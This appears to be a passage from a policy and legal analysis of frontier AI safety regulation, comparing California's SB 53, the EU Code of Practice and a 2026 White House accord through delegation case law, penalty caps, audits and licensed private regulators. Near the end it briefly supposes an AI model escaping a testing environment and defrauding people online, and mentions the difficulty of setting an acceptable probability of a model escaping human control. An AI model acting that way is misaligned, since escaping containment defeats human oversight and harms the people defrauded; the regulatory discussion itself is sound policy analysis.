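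The antimonopoly version of the objection is that established companies will write rules that newcomers struggle to meet. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) argues that the largest labs have positioned themselves as the natural choice to write AI safety rules, while smaller competitors face compliance costs that those labs can absorb. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass safety and transparency rules without shielding the leading companies from competition.

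SB 53 is a poor example of this danger because it doesn't require smaller developers to have a framework or large ones to accept a competitor's thresholds. Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, although he acknowledges that large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

The objection is stronger against the White House accord, whose six signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If Congress later required everyone to meet those standards, a start-up would have to follow rules that its largest competitors had designed around their own staff and systems. Audits could also put start-ups at a disadvantage, even if the rules were fair. There are few qualified auditors, so the established companies could hire most of them first, and a start-up might have to delay releasing its model until it found one.

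### What US law says about private rulemaking

The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) sets out the current federal rule on delegating power to private parties, drawing on two older coal cases. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would control.

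Congress tried again with a law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency could approve, reject or change. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld this arrangement because the boards were subordinate to the agency.

The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's income and costs every quarter, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the estimates to set the rate that telephone companies pay. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2% of covered revenue. The challengers argued that the private company was effectively setting the rate.

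The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the private company's board, approves its budget, writes the rules it applies and can revise its estimates. The Court did not think it mattered how often the FCC revised them, because private recommendations are acceptable if they can't take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given".

SB 53 would fail this test if the test applied, because a company's framework takes effect without any official's approval. However, the Court described the doctrine as a bar on laws that allow private bodies "to govern", and OpenAI's framework governs only OpenAI. The federal rule also developed as a limit on Congress, so a challenge to SB 53 would have to rely mainly on California's constitution or on the due process that the US Constitution requires of states.

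California's courts are fairly tolerant of delegation if the legislature decides the basic policy and provides safeguards. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court held that the city of Alhambra could tie its firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid. One safeguard was that Los Angeles had its own reasons to avoid overpaying. An AI developer has no comparable reason to set strict thresholds for itself, so a critic could argue that SB 53 lacks this kind of safeguard. The state could answer that the legislature itself decided the basic policy, which was to make developers publish and keep their promises, and the state would probably win.

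### Binding oneself and binding others

The best legal defence of SB 53 is that a developer's rules bind only that developer, not its competitors. This also limits who could bring a strong legal challenge. A developer penalised for breaking its own rule could hardly claim that someone else had imposed it. A resident who thinks the rule is too lenient has a reasonable political complaint but a weak legal one, because the nondelegation doctrine protects people from rules made by private parties and does not entitle them to stricter public rules.

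The law does take away some of residents' power to regulate AI through local government, though. According to CalMatters, SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore can't set a stricter threshold of its own. For catastrophic risk, the company's framework replaces rules that an elected local body might have written.

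SB 53's reference to industry practice blurs the distinction between co-regulation and delegation less than it seems to. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating" national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Under this requirement, a developer could explain that it considered a common practice and rejected it. Elsewhere, the law encourages, but does not require, developers to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

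Competitors' practices could still become binding in other ways. If a company promises in its framework to follow whatever the industry's leading forum recommends, its legal duty changes whenever the forum's members change those recommendations. But the company chose to make that promise and can withdraw it. A judge in a negligence case might also treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but the judge, not the companies, would make that decision.

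A federal law would most closely resemble the one in *Carter Coal* if it made the accord's future standards compulsory for companies outside the group, such as Microsoft and Amazon, without agency review. Congress could avoid the problem by having an agency approve the standards and telling it what policy to pursue. The policy guidance would be necessary because in *Schechter Poultry* (1935) the Court struck down industry codes that the president had approved under a law with almost no guiding standard. But since the Court does not ask how readily an agency approves standards, a law could be constitutional even if the agency approved everything the companies proposed.

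### Delegation and private standards in EU law

EU law is stricter on this last point. In *Meroni* (1958), an Italian steel company challenged a levy on scrap metal. The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run the levy. The European Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its supervision, but not broad discretion over policy. The arrangement was unlawful even though the High Authority kept the power to refuse approval. The FCC's arrangement survived in 2025 partly because the private company had so little discretion, so the two courts might have agreed about each other's cases despite the stricter EU rule.

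Under the EU Code, each company decides which level of systemic risk it will accept, which is a policy decision. But the Commission has kept the final say. It can find that a company followed the Code and still broke the AI Act, and it can order the company to reduce a risk. A challenge based on *Meroni* would therefore probably fail as long as the Commission uses these powers independently. The challenge would become more plausible if the Commission routinely treated a company's own choice as sufficient.

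The Code's influence on companies that refused to sign raises a different problem, similar to the one in *Fra.bo* (2012). A private German association certified copper pipe fittings, and German law presumed that certified fittings met the legal requirements. Certification was voluntary, but it was almost impossible to sell fittings without it. The European Court of Justice held that the association had to follow EU rules on the free movement of goods because its decisions effectively controlled access to the market.

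The Code has not reached that point. Meta refused to sign and still operates in the EU, and a developer that follows the Code gets no formal presumption of compliance. But non-signatories can expect more questions from the AI Office, which only began enforcing the rules in August 2026. If the office rejects every alternative Meta offers and accepts only the Code's measures, the Code will be mandatory in practice. Even then, this would differ from *Carter Coal*, since independent experts wrote the Code and the Commission approved it. Competitors have more direct influence in the Signatory Taskforce, where they can help shape interpretations that the AI Office might later apply to Meta. The AI Office chairs the taskforce, which makes the arrangement closer to *Sunshine Anthracite*, provided that the office makes its decisions independently.

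The European Court of Justice has also treated some private standards as part of the law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that it could interpret a privately written harmonised standard for building materials because the Commission had requested it and supervised the process. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it recognised a strong public interest in free access to such standards, since people need to know what the law requires.

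Anyone can read the EU Code, but the thresholds that matter are in each company's framework, and the company may have to publish only a summary of it. A court would probably distinguish one company's internal policy from a standard for a whole industry. But the reasoning about access is still persuasive, because a person exposed to a risk can't tell whether a company has stayed within a limit that only the company and the AI Office have seen.

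### The four tests applied

The table applies the four questions about who holds power over a rule to the main arrangements since 2023.

| | Who writes the rule | Who can reject it | Who checks compliance | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies and the White House, which named no drafters | Any company, by refusing to sign; afterwards nobody | No official body | Unclear; companies only "intend" to keep them until regulation arrives |
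| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Governments and companies agree on the outline; each company writes its framework | Nobody | No official body; watchdog groups compare published documents | Each company, if it explains why |
| EU Code, 2025 | Thirteen experts write the Code; each signatory writes its framework | The Commission can reject the whole Code, but does not approve frameworks in advance | The AI Office, with some outside evaluators | Each signatory can revise its framework but must inform the AI Office |
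| SB 53, 2025 | The legislature lists ten topics; each large developer writes its framework | Nobody in advance; the Attorney General can sue over a non-compliant document | The Attorney General, largely dependent on whistleblowers and public documents | Each developer, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |
| White House accord, 2026 | Companies and officials, from a draft by Mark Zuckerberg; each company sets its own minimum standards | Nobody outside the company | An auditor chosen by the company, reporting to its board | The signatories |

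Checking has improved the most since 2023, particularly in the EU. The power to reject has changed much less, and none of the five arrangements requires an official to approve a company's thresholds before the company relies on them. The EU Code comes closest to co-regulation, because a public authority can order a company to do more than its framework promises. SB 53 is enforced self-regulation without the approval step. The accord is still self-regulation, although the companies signed it at the White House.

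### What a broken promise could cost

The maximum penalties also differ greatly. SB 53 caps penalties at a flat $1 million per violation, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, while the EU's maximum is the higher of €15 million and 3% of turnover. The table treats one euro as worth one dollar for simplicity.

| | Revenue just above $500 million | Revenue of $20 billion |
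|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum for one violation | $1 million (0.2% of revenue) | $1 million (0.005%) |
| EU maximum | $15 million (3%) | $600 million (3%) |
| SB 53 violations needed to match the EU maximum | 15 | 600 |

Suppose a safety test would delay a new model by a week, costing a company with $20 billion in annual revenue 5% of that week's revenue, or about $19 million. If the company skipped the test and paid California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation, it would still be about $18 million better off. If it instead risked an EU fine of $600 million, skipping the test would stop being worthwhile once the chance of the full fine exceeded about 3%.

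These figures probably exaggerate the difference in practice. The EU amount is a ceiling, and the Commission has not yet fined an AI developer under the Act. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so the Attorney General could argue that a company that skipped ten promised tests broke its framework ten times. Lawsuits and bad publicity may also cost far more than the penalty. But California's cap does not grow with the company, so it is weakest against the developers with the most money and, usually, the most capable models. New York's higher cap for repeat violations helps only a little, since the $20 billion company would need 201 violations there to match the EU maximum.

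### Public minimum standards and a power to reject

ARI proposes that federal agencies set and enforce formal standards, starting from companies' existing best practices. It also wants agencies to have the power to update which models the rules cover and to act in an emergency. This would draw on much of the companies' knowledge but give a public body the final decision. An agency can also usually revise a rule faster than Congress can amend a statute.

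SaferAI found that companies' best practices are much stronger on governance than on risk analysis, which suggests that regulators should start with procedures. A regulator could reasonably require internal audits and a named risk officer now, but would find it much harder to set an acceptable probability that a model escapes human control.

Ball's main objection is that a central regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. They might, for example, seek a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's work. This objection is serious for a general AI regulator but weaker for an agency limited to catastrophic risk, because rules on stolen model weights and AI assistance with pathogens would do little to protect lawyers from competition with chatbots.

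Letting the office reject frameworks would correct the most important omission in SB 53, and might have prevented the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. Long delays could be avoided by having a framework take effect after 30 days unless the office objected. The FCC's rules in the 2025 case work similarly, giving the commission 14 days to make further changes after it publishes the rate.

An overworked office facing a deadline might accept every framework. Companies would also cite its approval in court as proof that they had been careful. A legislature could address both problems by requiring the office to publish its reasons for accepting each framework, and by stating that approval is not a defence to a negligence claim.

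### Assigned auditors and expiry dates

Having a public body assign the auditors would reduce the kind of conflict of interest that investigators found at Boeing. It would also answer part of the antimonopoly objection, since that body could ensure that newcomers got auditors as quickly as established companies did.

According to CalMatters, the audit clause that California's lawmakers deleted from SB 53 would also have had the auditor send its summary directly to the Attorney General within 30 days of completing the audit, so the company could not have delayed it. But, as in Illinois, auditors could not have strengthened a company's weak promise unless the law gave them a minimum standard to apply.

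Expiry dates would address the risk that a first step becomes permanent. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks every year but lets them decide whether an update is appropriate. A law could instead make each framework lapse after a year unless the company filed a new one and justified any commitment it had weakened. This would create a regular occasion for scrutiny, though companies might file the same text again.

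Putting an expiry date on an entire safety law is riskier, because opponents could end it by blocking a replacement. For a federal law, it would be better to let the preemption of state laws expire and keep the safety duties. Companies would get a single national rule for several years, and states could legislate again if Congress failed to update it. This is especially attractive because, as ARI warns, federal laws can take years to amend even when there is general agreement that they need to change. The main drawback is uncertainty for developers as the date approaches.

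### Licensed private regulators

Ball instead proposes that a public commission license several private regulators with technical expertise and independence from industry. These regulators would compete for developers' business. Each would publish safety standards, certify the developers that chose to join and audit them every year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

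Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball proposes to deter this through collective punishment. If a lax regulator's client caused a major harm, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence, and all of its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid lax regulators. But if most of the leading developers used the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits, and the threat would be much weaker.

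The scheme has advantages over SB 53. Somebody other than the developer would write the standard, and a public body could remove the author. It would also let regulators specialise, for instance in models with published weights. To keep regulators independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the regulators' boards, and capping their proportion of the staff. But he would not give the commission broad rulemaking power, so it could not easily correct a bad standard, even though it could close a bad regulator.

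Ball would keep developers liable for accidents they cause themselves. In 2025 he said OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escaped from a testing environment and began defrauding people on the internet. The protection would therefore not have covered the 2026 attack on Hugging Face. It would matter much more if a customer used a model to help make a weapon.

In that situation, Ball's plan raises a more serious delegation problem than SB 53 does. Companies that join agree to the private regulator's standards, but those standards would also affect people who might be injured and had no part in choosing them. A stranger harmed by the misuse of a certified model would lose the right to sue because a private organisation had judged the developer careful enough. This problem would remain even though a legislature can limit the right to sue and the commission's oversight would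 help defend the scheme in court.

Ball also describes a milder version in which certification would create only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could try to prove otherwise, and a judge could decide that the private standard was too low. Developers would gain less from joining, and Ball expects that some might decline, but the public could still challenge the standard without waiting for the commission to act.
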